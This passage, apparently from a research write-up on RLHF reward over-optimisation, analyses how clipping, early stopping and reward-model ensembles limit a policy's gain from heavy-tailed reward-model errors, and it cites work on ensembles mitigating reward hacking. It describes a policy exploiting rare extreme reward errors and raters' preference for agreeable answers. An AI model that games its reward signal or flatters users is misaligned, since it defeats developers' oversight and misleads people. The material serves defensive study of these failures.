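Bounding the reward removes heavy tails. If the errors lie in an interval of width B, a policy can gain at most B·√(KL/2) from them under reverse KL, which is 0.33 for B = 1 and KL = 0.22. The bound has to be close to the range of ordinary scores to help much. In the example with cubic tails, at the same KL, clipping the error at 10,000 still allows a gain of about 100, while with clipping at 10 no policy can gain more than about 0.8. Over-optimisation can still happen with bounded rewards, since the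 construction in which DPO fails at every η has rewards between 0 and 1.

Clipping also discards information when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would become insensitive to very large gains and losses. They also warn against applying a bounded function to the policy's average reward instead of to each response's reward. A policy with a large average reward would then gain almost nothing from more reward, so its best strategy would be to reduce the KL divergence and return to the quality of π0.

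Early stopping does not solve the heavy-tail problem in principle, because a policy can exploit a heavy tail at a tiny KL divergence. In practice, training must first find the extreme responses, which are rare. In the example, a million samples from π0 have about a one-in-a-million chance of including an error above 10,000. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 would gain about 12 from errors at a KL divergence of 5.9, although another policy could gain 150 at 0.003. Early stopping therefore works partly because the search is weak, and the same KL budget would give less protection against a stronger optimiser. A developer can also stop when fresh human judgements stop improving. This works for any error the judges can recognise, but it needs new labels throughout training.

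Ensembles train several reward models and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. If five models have independent errors with the cubic tail, the chance that all five exceed x is x^(−15). Gaining at least 100 from errors above 10,000 then requires a KL divergence of 1.3 instead of 0.22. But the tail is still heavy, and using errors above a million lowers this to 0.02. An ensemble can help more under a chi-squared penalty because it can make the variance of the error finite. If a single model's error has a tail that falls like x^(−1.5), its variance is infinite, but the lower of two such independent errors has a tail of x^(−3) and a finite variance.

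Real ensembles have correlated errors, which weakens both calculations. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models that learn from the same raters are likely to share any preference those raters have for agreeable answers, and taking the lowest score would not remove that preference.
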